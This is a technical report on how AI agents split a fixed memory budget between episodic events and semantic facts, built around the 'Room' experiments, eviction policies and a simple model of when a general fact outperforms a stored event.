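# Episodic, semantic and working memory in AI agents under a fixed capacity budget

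## Kinds of memory and what a capacity budget limits

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Most agents need a memory because the information that matters at one step often appeared many steps earlier, and in practice that memory has a limited size. *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems* (Kim, Cochez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a nursing home robot that reminds residents to take their pills. Remembering when and where it saw each resident with their pills would help, but the robot cannot keep every sighting. When the one it needs is sometimes missing, it can use general knowledge about where people keep pills and say, "You left your pills in the cabinet."

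That answer is a guess, right for residents who use the cabinet but wrong for the one who leaves her pills on the windowsill. But it takes up little memory, because a single fact about pills covers the whole building. The agent's designer has to decide how to divide limited memory between particular sightings and general facts like this one.

### Episodic, semantic and working memory

The names for these two kinds of content come from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who contrasted them in a 1972 book chapter. In 1987, Tulving wrote that the idea came from a conference on memory where three papers used a new term, "semantic memory", for the knowledge behind language. This did not seem to be the kind of memory psychologists had studied since the 1880s, so the older kind needed a name too. Tulving took "episodic" from a book that used the phrase "nonepisodic memory".

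Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, trace how the definitions changed. In 1972 Tulving defined episodic memory as memory for "temporally dated episodes or events" and the relations among them in time and space. He called semantic memory "a mental thesaurus" of organised knowledge about words, their meanings and the rules for using them, with no record of how the person learned it. By 1983 he had widened semantic memory to knowledge of the world in general, and he also claimed that either system can operate without the other. He still thought that the two interact nearly all the time, and that a person can sometimes use one to answer a question meant for the other. The care robot does this when it answers a question about one resident's pills from general knowledge about pills.

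"Alice's pills were on the windowsill at step 42" is an episodic memory because it records a particular event with a time and a place. "Pills are usually in the cabinet" is a semantic memory, and it doesn't record which sightings it came from.

Working memory is the small set of information that the robot holds ready for its current job. Halfway through its round, this includes the facts that it has visited Alice and Bob, has Carol's cup in its gripper, and must still find Dan. In *Working Memory*, Baddeley (2012) describes the human version as a limited-capacity system for both storing and manipulating information over short periods, and reserves "short-term memory" for simple storage. Baddeley and Graham Hitch tested the idea in the early 1970s by asking students to remember strings of digits while solving grammatical reasoning problems. The heaviest load made the students about 50% slower,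 but their error rate stayed at around 5%. In agents that run on a large language model, the usual counterpart is the context window, the text that the model receives in a single call. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) compares the window to the store and the model to the part that manipulates the information. Psychologists also speak of procedural memory, which covers skills such as riding a bicycle and, in agents, reusable routines.

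The terms episodic, semantic and working memory reached language agents partly through older designs such as Soar, which combines a small working memory with long-term stores. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Remember* that using these terms is not evidence that a language model's memory works like a person's.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, "episodic memory" often has a different meaning. It is a table of states, actions and returns, where a return is the total reward that followed an action. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the rule for updating the table. At the end of a run, for each state and action it met, the agent overwrites the stored return only if the new one is higher. The care robot could use such a table to work out that turning left at the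 lift once led to a good round, but not to recall where Alice's pills were. *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory* (2020) objects that usage in this field has moved away from Tulving's, for whom episodic memory was a kind of mental time travel.

### Partial observability and stored facts

The robot needs a memory because it sees only one room at a time. This condition, in which an agent observes only part of the world, is called partial observability. The robot uses its memory in place of the full state of the building, which it can't observe. In Du's account, the memory serves as a belief state, a summary of everything observed so far that should be sufficient for choosing the next action.

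How far back an agent must remember depends on the task. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap between an event and the decision that depends on it, and compares that gap with the number of steps the agent can process at once (*K*). If the robot sees the pills at step 42 and has to answer at step 60, the gap is 19 steps, counting both ends. With *K* = 20, the sighting is still among the steps the agent can process when it answers, but an agent with *K* = 10 needs a longer-term store. If every gap in a task equals one, the current observation is enough, so the task does not test memory, whatever memory the agent has.

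Many of the simpler agents store their observations as a knowledge graph, a set of facts written as subject, relation and object. Kim and Cochez's group adds a fourth item to each fact. In an episodic entry, this is a time, as in (Alice's pills, at location, windowsill, 42). A semantic entry drops the owner's name, and its fourth item is a strength, as in (pills, at location, cabinet, 3), where 3 is the number of times the agent has chosen to store that fact in semantic memory. Either kind counts as one entry against the capacity budget.

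### Writing, consolidating, evicting and retrieving

Writing, one of four things an agent can do with a store, means adding a new observation to it. Observations usually wait first in a short-term buffer until the agent moves them to the store or drops them. Because *n* waiting observations can be kept or dropped in 2ⁿ combinations, the agent in *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) judges each observation separately.

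Consolidation turns several events into a general fact or a summary. Du's example is an assistant whose user corrected a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The assistant can replace the three events with one fact, that the user prefers the day before the month. This saves room, and the fact also applies to dates that have not come up yet, but the assistant loses the details specific to each correction. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that a summary may do well on average yet lack the one identifier or date that a later action needs.

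Retrieval means finding the entries that are relevant to the current question or step. The care robot would look for sightings of Alice's pills, take the most recent, and use its general facts only if it found none.

Eviction makes room by removing something. Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026), in *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment*, attach three numbers to each stored fact, and each number supports its own eviction rule. Suppose the robot's store is full with these entries:

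| Entry | Added at step | Last used at step | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's pills are on the windowsill | 10 | 58 | 2 |
| Bob's glasses are in the lounge | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Carol's cane is by the door | 40 | 52 | 1 |

The oldest-first policy ("first in, first out", or FIFO) removes the memory about Alice's pills. Least recently used (LRU) removes the one about Bob's glasses, and least frequently used (LFU) removes the one about Carol's cane.

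The choice among the rules may matter less than this suggests. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) compared them in language agents partway through a task. All three earned a mean reward of 0.396 in one setting and 0.625 or 0.626 in another. Belady's rule, which uses knowledge of what the agent will need later, reached 0.490 and 0.668. No agent can run that rule in real use, but its scores give an idea of how much the simple rules lose by relying only on the past. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) argues that LRU makes sense where entries lose value steadily as they age, as sightings of pills probably do. A penicillin allergy noted on the day Alice moved in doesn't lose value that way, but if nobody has asked about it since, all three rules would remove it early.

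Ignoring the order of events can also cause errors when new facts replace old ones. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, study logs that record when a service gained or lost permission to write to a database. Suppose the log holds *m* such events for one service, alternately granting and withdrawing permission, and the memory keeps *b* of them without regard to their order, for example by how closely their wording matches the question. Guo and Guo prove that, over pairs of histories that differ only in the order of the last two events, any reader of that memory errs at least 1/2 − *b*/(*m* − 1) of the time. With 101 events and room for 10, the error rate is at least 40%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping only the last event to take effect for each permission avoids these errors, provided the reader applies the rules correctly. The space this needs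 depends on the number of permissions, not the length of the log.

### What a budget counts

The simplest budget counts entries. In the 2026 experiments on temporal knowledge graphs, the store's capacity ranged from 0 to 512 facts. This kind of budget is easy to reason about, but it ignores how much each entry covers. A fact about everyone's pills takes up one entry, and so does a single sighting of Alice's pills.

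Language agents usually have a budget in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The number of tokens sets only an upper limit on how many bits a memory can hold. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry about 17 bits, so a 4,000-token memory can hold at most about 69,000 bits. Text written for a model to read holds far less. In Guo and Guo's benchmark, a permission without an expiry date has only seven possible values (no record, or a grant or withdrawal from one of three ranks of source), which is less than 3 bits. The formats they tested used about 20 tokens for each item of the state, which could in principle carry 340 bits, so most of a token budget goes to wording.

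The remaining unit is the model's own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of about 2 bits per parameter, measured on one model, for a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. At 3.6 bits each, a million parameters hold around fifty times the theoretical maximum of that 4,000-token memory. But Han and colleagues note that information stored in parameters is harder to inspect and correct than a line of text.

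Budgets differ in where the limit applies as well as in their unit. Some limit what the agent stores, and others limit what the model sees at one step. *BudgetBench* (2026) defines the second kind exactly. A memory strategy takes the whole message history *H* and a budget *B*, and returns a shorter list *H′* of at most *B* tokens. The model receives only *H′*, but the history itself can keep growing. *FlexA-Mem* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) works this way. It keeps all the raw text and makes a new choice at each call about what to show the model.

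If storage is limited, the robot has to choose what to keep before anyone asks a question, and it cannot recover what it drops. If only the model's input is limited, the record of seeing Alice's pills stays in storage, but retrieval may miss it. Knowing the question before selecting information is an advantage. Guo and Guo's method keeps only the current state, which it selects before the question arrives. On their first set of tasks, after 256 events, a retriever that kept the whole log and picked out the relevant lines once it had the question did as well as their method.

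Smaller models become less accurate as the log grows, even when they are shown all of it. Guo and Guo gave models of 7 to 32 billion parameters the full log, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 72–86% after eight or sixteen events to 48–55% after 256. A reasoning model of 120 billion parameters scored 95% at 256 events and 87% at 1,024. Stronger models can probably handle longer logs before they need a separate memory, but they still have to process the whole log at each call.

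### Three things an agent may need from its memory

The answer to a question about an individual, such as "Where are Alice's pills?", depends on one event, usually the latest of its kind. An agent that no longer has that event in memory can only guess. Exact wording often matters too, as when a user asks for a date from a conversation weeks ago.

A new member of staff might instead ask where residents usually keep their pills. No single sighting settles this, and a sighting of Alice's pills on her windowsill would mislead. The robot could answer from a general fact stored as one entry, or work the answer out from many stored sightings if it had room for them.

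Keeping track of an unfinished task is different again, because often nobody asks a question. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that must log in to an app, list its commands and read their documentation before it can send money. If those steps drop out of its context, it starts them again. Searching its memory is unlikely to help, because nothing about sending money suggests looking for an earlier login. The agent needs a running record of what it has done, which a summary can provide well, and occasionally an exact string from an earlier step, which a summary tends to lose.

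## The Room: an agent that files each observation as an event, a general fact or nothing

In 2023 Kim and colleagues built a simulated room, called the Room, to test how an agent should use a fixed number of memory entries for events and general facts. The agent decides only whether to store each observation as an event, store it as a general fact or discard it. It doesn't move around or work out answers, so the Room is the cleanest early test of the choice between the two memory stores. Most later experiments also require the agent to explore, search or write text, and any of these can hide the effect of memory.

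### The people, the objects and the questions

The Room contains 64 people, 16 types of object and 28 locations for objects. About half of the objects are in a typical place for their type, such as a laptop on a desk. The typical places come from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday facts compiled from sources including experts, crowd-sourcing and games (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016, *ConceptNet 5.5*).

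At each step the agent sees one person's object and its location, such as (Alice's laptop, at location, desk, 42), then answers a question such as (Bob's cup, at location, ?). It earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A run has 128 observations and 128 questions, so the highest possible score is 128. According to PyPI's *The Room environment*, the software's documentation, the agent now loses a point for each wrong answer, which would turn a score of 109 into 90.

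An agent that guessed at random among the 28 locations would get four or five answers right, while one that knew only the typical place for each type of object would get about 64 right.

Every question in the Room is about the location of a particular person's object, so a general fact, such as where laptops usually are, is useful only for guessing where one person's laptop is.

### What happens to one observation

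A new observation goes into a short-term buffer with room for one entry. The agent has to deal with it before the next one arrives, and it has three possible actions:

- **Forget it.** The observation disappears.
- **Store it as an event.** If the event store is full, the oldest event goes.
- **Store it as a general fact.** The entry drops the owner's name and starts with a strength of 1. If the same fact is already there, its strength goes up by 1 instead. If the fact store is full, the weakest fact goes.

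The environment then answers the question using what the agent has stored. It uses the newest event about that person's object or, if there is none, the strongest fact about that type of object.

Suppose an agent has room for two events and two facts, and makes these choices:

| Step | What the agent sees | Stored as | Events afterwards | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's laptop on the desk | Fact | None | Laptop: desk (strength 1) |
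| 2 | Bob's laptop on the desk | Fact | None | Laptop: desk (strength 2) |
| 3 | Carol's laptop on the sofa | Event | Carol's laptop: sofa | Laptop: desk (strength 2) |
| 4 | Dan's cup on the shelf | Event | Carol's laptop: sofa; Dan's cup: shelf | Laptop: desk (strength 2) |
| 5 | Emma's cup in the bath | Event | Dan's cup: shelf; Emma's cup: bath | Laptop: desk (strength 2) |

After step 4, the agent's three entries give the right answer for all four people, because a single fact covers both Alice and Bob. But at step 5, storing the observation about Emma's cup pushes out the event about Carol's laptop. If the next question is about that laptop, the environment falls back on the general fact and gives the wrong answer, "desk".

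The agent could have avoided this by storing Dan's cup as a fact at step 4, since the fact store had a free entry. "Cups are on the shelf" would have been a poor generalisation from one cup, but it would have given the right answer about Dan. The two event entries would then have been free for Carol and Emma. So the best action depends on what is already in both stores as well as on the observation.

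### How the agent learns what to keep

The agent learns from its score, but the score arrives late. Storing Carol's laptop at step 3 may earn nothing until a question about it at step 40, and by then the agent has made dozens of other choices. Q-learning is a standard method for this problem. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that the agent can expect from that point on. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

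*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *s′* is the next situation. The term max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far each step moves the estimate.

Suppose the estimated value of storing Carol's laptop as an event is 5.0. The agent stores it that way, the next answer is right (*r* = 1), and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 6.0. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted future value is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5.0 to 6.4, to 5.14.

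Over many runs, the value of a right answer at step 40 spreads back to the choice at step 3. The method first learns that having Carol's laptop in memory is good just before a question about it. It then learns that the situations leading there are good, and so on back to the moment when the agent stored the event.

The Room has far too many possible situations for the simplest form of Q-learning, which keeps its estimates in a table. A person, an object type and a location can be combined in 64 × 16 × 28 = 28,672 ways, so sixteen event entries could have about 10⁷¹ different contents. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the values with a neural network, following the method that *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented for video games. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to find out what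 happens. It saves its past steps and trains the network on random samples of them.

The network takes the contents of the buffer, the event store and the fact store as input, but not the upcoming question. It outputs three numbers, one for each action.

The capacity budget counts the entries in the two stores, but not the network's parameters or the saved steps, which matter only during training. Typical places come from the same source in every run, so the network could learn from experience that laptops are typically on desks, not in baths. This knowledge, held in the uncounted parameters, would help the agent choose what to store, but the agent couldn't use it to answer questions directly, because answers come only from the entries.

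### Scores at different budgets

Kim and colleagues tested budgets from 2 to 64 entries. They compared their learning agent with agents that had only one of the two stores. They also tested a version of the learning agent that begins each run with typical places already in its fact store. Both learning agents split their budget equally between events and facts. These are average scores out of 128:

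| Total budget | Agent | Event entries | Fact entries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Events only | 8 | 0 | 35.0 |
| 8 | Facts only | 0 | 8 | 61.6 |
| 32 | Events only | 32 | 0 | 90.6 |
| 32 | Facts only | 0 | 32 | 91.6 |
| 32 | Learned | 16 | 16 | 109.1 |
| 32 | Learned, prefilled facts | 16 | 16 | 116.5 |
| 64 | Events only | 64 | 0 | 128.0 |
| 64 | Learned | 32 | 32 | 117.9 |
| 64 | Learned, prefilled facts | 32 | 32 | 123.8 |

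The perfect score with 64 events implies three things about the Room. The questions must be about objects the agent has already seen, since it has seen only one object at the first question. No object can have moved between the agent's last sighting of it and the question. The sighting the agent needs must always be among the last 64, which would be the case if it met the 64 people in a fixed order. The documentation on PyPI is consistent with this, since its settings for random people and random questions are both off by default.

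These conditions also explain most of the score when the agent can store eight events. Suppose each question is equally likely to be about anyone the agent has met so far. The agent remembers everyone for the first eight steps, half of the people it has met at step 16, and an eighth from step 64 onward. Adding up these chances over the run gives about 32 right answers, close to the reported 35.0. The same sum for 32 events gives about 86, close to the reported 90.6. The small differences might come from lucky guesses or from how the environment picks its questions.

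With a budget of eight entries, storing facts works much better than storing events. It also yields more right answers than the 32 or so that typical placements would suggest, given that eight facts can cover only half of the sixteen object types at a time and objects are in their typical place only half the time.

The agent got nearly twice that. One likely reason is that a fact can score a point without being true in general. If Dan's cup is the only cup so far, "cups are on the shelf" gives the right answer about it, even if other people keep theirs elsewhere. Early in a run most object types have had only one or two owners, so many "general" facts record where one person's object is but leave out the person's name. This would also explain how 32 facts reached 91.6, well above the 64 or so they would get from typical places alone.

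The result at small budgets doesn't always hold. In *A Machine With Human-Like Memory Systems*, Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2022) used hand-written rules in an earlier version of the Room and found that an agent storing only events did best when capacity was low.

With 32 entries, the two single-store agents are only one point apart. The learned agent, which uses both stores, does clearly better, making about 19 mistakes per run, roughly half as many as either single-store agent. It has only sixteen event entries, but it doesn't have to use them for people whose objects a fact already covers.

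At 64 entries the order reverses, and the events-only agent scores higher than the learned agent. It can hold everyone's object, so it doesn't need to guess, while the learned agent has given half its space to facts. An agent with 32 event entries scores 90.6. Adding 32 more event entries raises the score by 37.4 points, while adding 32 fact entries and the learned policy for using them raises it by only 27.3. In the Room, general facts are therefore a good use of space only when there are too many individuals to remember.

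### What the agent learned to store

The agent with prefilled facts learned never to add a general fact. Its facts are already correct, so storing another typical placement would only strengthen a fact it already has. Storing an unusual placement would add a misleading fact, and could push out a correct one if the store was full. Its only useful actions are therefore to forget an observation or store it as an event.

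With facts like these, the most efficient policy is to forget typical placements and store only the exceptions. Alice's and Bob's laptops on their desks would take no event entries, and Carol's laptop on the sofa would take one. About 32 of the 64 people have an object in an unusual place, so an event store of 32 entries would be just large enough in an average run. Some runs have more exceptions, which may be one reason the prefilled agent scored 123.8 rather than 128 at the largest budget.

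An agent that starts with an empty fact store has a harder job, because it has to build its facts from the same observations it is filing. For example, it mistakenly stored "kitchen" as the general location of trains. The strength of a fact does little to prevent such mistakes at first, because the fact stored from the first train gets a strength of 1 whether or not that train's location is typical.

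More observations don't always correct the mistake. With 64 people and 16 types of object, each type has four owners on average. If each owner has an even chance of using the typical place, the chance that none of the four does is 1 in 16. So on average, about one type per run would never appear in its typical place, and any general fact the agent stores about that type will be wrong.

This mistake may still earn the agent points. If someone's train is in the kitchen, storing "trains are in the kitchen" helps the agent answer questions about that train, but not about trains elsewhere. The agent gets its reward for right answers in the current run, so its training doesn't distinguish a sound generalisation from a useful record of one object. The mistake would matter more if the agent carried its facts into a different building.

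Prefilled facts added 7.4 points at 32 entries and 5.9 at 64, both because the prefilled agent avoids such errors and because it can use its facts from the first step.

### Limits of the experiment

The Room supplies the rules for retrieval and eviction, so it tests only what an agent stores. Those rules suit this environment well. Using the newest event is always right when objects stay where the agent last saw them. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 environment, where objects keep moving out of sight, an old event can be a worse guide than a general fact. If Alice's laptop was on the sofa a hundred steps ago, "laptops are on desks" may now be the better guess, but an agent following The Room's 2023 rule would still answer "sofa".

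Choosing among events is also harder in such an environment. Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability*, give the example of an agent with two records of Sarah's location. The agent has used the older record, which places her in the living room, five times, and the newer one, which places her in the kitchen, only once. Picking the newest record gives "kitchen", while picking the most used gives "living room". Their agent learns which of these rules to apply, and also which rule to use for evicting records.

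The Room also has only one relation, "at location", so the agent never has to choose between storing where laptops are and storing who uses them or what they are for. With more relations, the same number of entries would have to cover more kinds of question, and a fact about one relation would not help answer questions about another. The agent also has no unfinished task to track, so the experiment tests little of working memory beyond the one-entry buffer.

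The prefilled facts come from the same source as the typical placements, so they match the Room exactly, and the agent doesn't have to learn them from observations. A robot that arrived in a real care home with general knowledge about where people keep pills could be wrong, because the residents might all keep theirs on windowsills. The gains from prefilling are therefore a better estimate of the benefit of perfect prior knowledge than of an ordinary knowledge base.

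The equal split between events and facts probably hurt the learning agents most at the largest budget. The environment uses only the strongest fact about each type of object, so with sixteen types, no more than sixteen facts can affect the answers at any moment. An agent with 32 fact entries has at least sixteen that it can't use, and each could have held an event about one more person's object. The agent can't use fact entries for events, because it chooses what goes into each store but not how large the stores are. The software allows different sizes, and the documentation includes an example with eight event entries and sixteen fact entries. The best split depends on how many people own each type of object and how often they keep it in the typical place.

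## When a general fact is worth more than another event

An agent in the Room environment scored far better with facts than with events when its memory held eight entries, but better with events when it held 64. A short calculation shows roughly the capacity at which events should become more useful than facts, and why. The calculation is this report's own, so it can be tested against the scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2023.

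### What one entry adds

Suppose an agent answers questions about *N* individuals, such as the 64 people's objects in the Room, and each comes up equally often. The individuals fall into *K* categories of equal size (the 16 types of object). Each one matches the typical state of its category with probability *p*. The agent holds *E* events, each about a different individual, and *S* facts, each about a different category. It answers from an event if it has one and from a fact otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

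accuracy = *E*/*N* + (1 − *E*/*N*) × (*S*/*K*) × *p*

The first term is the share of questions that an event answers, and the model assumes that events are always right. For any other question, the agent needs a fact about the right category, which it has with probability *S*/*K*. The individual must also be typical, which happens with probability *p*.

If the memory is empty, one event raises accuracy by 1/*N* and one fact raises it by *p*/*K*. So the first entry should be a fact when

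*Np* > *K*

A stored event lets the agent answer correctly about one individual, while a general fact lets it answer correctly about every typical member of a category. A category has *N*/*K* members, of which *Np*/*K* are typical on average, so a fact is the better first entry when *Np*/*K* is greater than one. In the Room, each type of object has four owners on average, and two of them keep it in the typical place, so the first fact is worth two events. If 30 residents of a care home each owned a different kind of keepsake, a fact about one kind would help with one resident at most, so the robot should store events.

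Facts and events each become less valuable as memory holds more of the other. A fact doesn't help with a question that an event already answers, so with 32 events in the Room's memory, a fact helps with one person instead of two. With all 16 facts in memory, an extra event only raises the chance of a correct answer about one person from 50% to 100%, which counts as helping with half a person.

### Why the best split is at one end

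Now fix the total budget at *C* = *E* + *S*. Substituting *E* = *C* − *S* and multiplying by *N* gives the expected number of individuals that the agent gets right:

*C* + *S* × [(*N* − *C*)*p*/*K* − 1] + *S*² × *p*/*K*

The coefficient of *S*² is positive, so the curve is convex in *S* and its highest point is at one end. The best split therefore holds either no facts or as many as fit, up to one per category. Replacing an event with a fact leaves one more individual without an event, which makes every other fact in memory a little more useful.

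In the Room, for example, an agent that fills its 40 memory entries with events alone answers correctly for 40 of the 64 people. Replacing four events with facts lowers this to 39.5, replacing eight brings it back to 40, and replacing sixteen raises it to 44. A designer who tried only a few facts would wrongly conclude that facts were not worth storing.

Here is the number of people, out of 64, that the model expects an agent to get right at different budgets:

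| Total entries | Events only | Facts only | All 16 facts, the rest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 16 | Does not fit |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 | 40 |
| 48 | 48 | 32 | 48 |
| 64 | 64 | 32 | 56 |

Storing only facts and storing only events perform equally well at a capacity of 32 entries. Storing all 16 facts and filling the remaining space with events beats storing only events until capacity reaches *C* = *N* + *K* − *K*/*p*, which is 64 + 16 − 32 = 48 entries. Above 48, so few people lack a stored event that the 16 facts are worth less than 16 more events.

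### The 2023 scores

The measurements show the tie at 32 entries, where the events-only agent scored 90.6 and the facts-only agent scored 91.6. The facts-only agent was ahead at every smaller budget, from 22.4 against 17.4 with two entries to 84.2 against 56.8 with sixteen. The learning agents, which used both stores, beat the events-only agent at 32 entries and lost to it at 64. This fits a crossing at 48, but Kim and colleagues tested no budget between 32 and 64, so the exact crossing point is unknown.

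The scores are much higher than the model's. Being right about half the people should earn 64 of the 128 points, not 91. For events, most of the difference comes from the easier early questions.

The earlier sum, which gave about 32 points for eight events, left out the one-entry buffer. The buffer lets an agent with *C* event entries remember *C* + 1 people. With it included, the expected score for budgets below 64 is

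(*C* + 1) × (2 + *H*(64) − *H*(*C* + 1))

where *H*(*n*) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. With eight entries, the first nine questions contribute 9 points, those from there to step 64 about 17.2, and the rest 9.

| Event entries | Predicted score | Measured score (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.7 | 17.4 ± 1.0 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 23.6 ± 2.7 |
| 8 | 35.2 | 35.0 ± 2.3 |
| 16 | 56.2 | 56.8 ± 4.1 |
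| 32 | 87.6 | 90.6 ± 5.0 |

The prediction is off by more than one standard deviation only at the smallest budget. Counting the buffer as an extra entry is an assumption, since Kim and colleagues' retrieval rule searches only the two long-term stores. But without that entry, the prediction for two entries falls to 10.5, and the fit is worse at all five budgets.

The facts-only scores are harder to correct. Early in a run, many "facts" really record one person's object, which adds points that the model leaves out. The model also assumes that every fact is equally useful, but an agent that drops its weakest fact tends to keep the ones that come up most often. The first eight fact entries added 61.6 points, and the next eight added only 22.6.

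This also weakens the all-or-nothing result. Under the model, an agent with eight events and eight facts should be right about 22 people, and an agent with sixteen facts about 32. In the experiment, the agent that split its sixteen entries and learned its own facts scored 85.3, and the facts-only agent scored 84.2. If the first few facts are the best ones, the later ones may not be worth the events they replace, and a mixture can do as well as storing only events or only facts.

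### The 2022 Room, where events won

An earlier version of the Room gave the opposite result at small budgets. It has ten people and ten types of object, and each type has one typical location. As in the later version, each step brings one observation and one question worth a point, but a run lasts 1,000 steps.

People choose an object's typical location with probability 0.7. A person moves the object with probability 0.1 and switches to a different object with probability 0.1. Two people trade places with probability 0.5, which imitates an agent walking around the room.

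The agents in this version don't learn from rewards. Kim and colleagues wrote four policies by hand and gave each the same total number of entries. Two of them store only events or only facts, with the same rules for eviction and retrieval as in 2023. The other two use both stores, again trying an event before a fact:

- **Events and facts.** The agent gives half its space to each. When the event store fills up, it looks for similar events that it can compress into one fact.
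- **Events and prefilled facts.** Its fact store starts with typical locations from ConceptNet, and any space left over there goes to events.

When capacity was low, the events-only agent did best. As capacity grew, facts began to help, and the agent with prefilled facts did especially well. The evidence is weak because the comparison comes from a single run and the scores appear only in a chart. An archived results page for Kim and colleagues lists 700 points for a hand-written agent with 32 entries, but not the agent's policy. An agent that knew only the typical locations would score about the same on average.

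Kim and colleagues also compared one agent with 32 memory entries to a pair of agents with 16 each that pooled their memories. The pair answered more questions, probably because two agents see two people at each step and so observe more of the room, rather than because they use memory better.

The number of people per category may explain why storing events worked better in 2022 and storing facts worked better in 2023. Learning can't explain the difference, because the single-store agents followed the same rules in both years. In the 2022 Room, *Np* is 10 × 0.7 = 7, which is below *K* = 10, so a fact helps with 0.7 people on average, while an event helps with one. Under the model, eight events should therefore give correct answers for eight people, and eight facts for 5.6.

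This calculation assumes that each person has one object at a time, which fits the description of the environment, where each person "selects one object" and places it somewhere. But Kim and colleagues don't say how questions are chosen. If a question could be about any pairing of a person with a type of object, *N* would be 100 and *Np* would be 70, and storing facts should have worked much better than storing events. It seems unlikely that the questions cover every pairing, because most pairings would have no location at any given moment.

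The margin may still be smaller than the gap between 7 and 10. If ten people each pick one of ten types at random, only about 6.5 types are in use at once, and an agent that builds facts from its observations will mostly store facts about those. Setting *K* to 6.5 instead of 10 gives a near tie.

Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a small store doesn't hold enough memories to learn general knowledge from. This could well be true of the agents that build their own facts. But the agent with prefilled facts has nothing to learn, and it also did worse than the events-only agent at low capacity. The model does account for this. With eight entries, that agent's expected accuracy is about 56% if it gives half of them to facts and 57% if it gives them all, against 80% for storing only events.

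The 2023 scores also suggest that the learning explanation doesn't always hold. With a capacity of two entries, an agent that learned all its facts from scratch beat one that stored events. With eight, the learning agent that started with an empty fact store scored 60.4, compared with 59.2 for the one that started with prefilled facts. So an agent can learn useful facts with a small store, at least when each fact applies to several people. The two versions of the Room also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would vary only the number of people.

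### Events that go out of date

The model does not explain the other half of the 2022 result, that facts became useful as capacity grew. Under the model, ten events are enough to answer every question about ten people, so facts should be useless to an agent with room for more than ten entries.

The likely reason is that objects move, and the model leaves this out. Suppose each object has a one-in-ten chance of moving at every step. An event and a fact give different answers only if the agent last saw the object in an unusual place. After *k* steps the object is still there with probability 0.9ᵏ, and it is in its typical place with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ). The event is still the better guess after eight steps, at 43% to 40%, but the fact is better after nine, at 43% to 39%.

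With ten people to watch one at a time, many of the agent's latest sightings will be at least that old, so extra event entries will mostly hold records that are no longer reliable. People also change objects. An agent that has seen Karen only with a laptop has no event to use when asked about her new cup, but a fact about cups would let it make a reasonable guess.

### Facts that are wrong and questions that cluster

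The model also assumes that every stored fact gives the correct typical state. If a learned fact is correct only with probability *q*, then *pq* replaces *p*, and the first entry should be a fact when *Npq* > *K*. In the 2023 Room, this condition holds only if more than half of the learned facts are correct.

According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents built on language models can often benefit from single past episodes but don't reliably turn them into stable, reusable abstractions. In one test, the agents worked through a stream of puzzles and could keep, delete or consolidate their episodes. They kept episodes by default, and did better than agents that had to consolidate. The paper recommends keeping episodes as the safer default for today's models. In the formula, this means using a low *q*, though the advice would change if models became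 better at consolidation.

Users don't ask about everyone equally often either. In the 2023 Room, the first fact adds *p*/*K*, or about 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, and an event about an average person adds about 1.6. If 5% of the questions are about one person, an event about that person adds 5 points, so it is a better first entry than the fact even though *Np* is twice *K*. A care robot could benefit from keeping a record of the one resident who loses her glasses every day and using general facts for the others.

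### Storing only the exceptions

The formula assumes that the agent chooses which events to store without considering the facts in its memory. It therefore understates what an agent can achieve by storing only the events that are exceptions to those facts, which is the policy that suits the Room when the facts are prefilled.

Take a care home with eight residents, where four own glasses and four own canes. Two pairs of glasses and two canes are in their typical places, and the other four objects are somewhere unusual. Here *N* = 8, *K* = 2 and *p* = 0.5. The number of residents that the agent can expect to get right is:

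| Total entries | Events only | Two facts, any events | Two facts, exceptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

With six entries, an agent can store the two facts, which cover the four typical objects, and four events, which cover the rest, so it is right about every object. An agent that chooses which events to store at random wastes about half of them on objects that a fact already covers.

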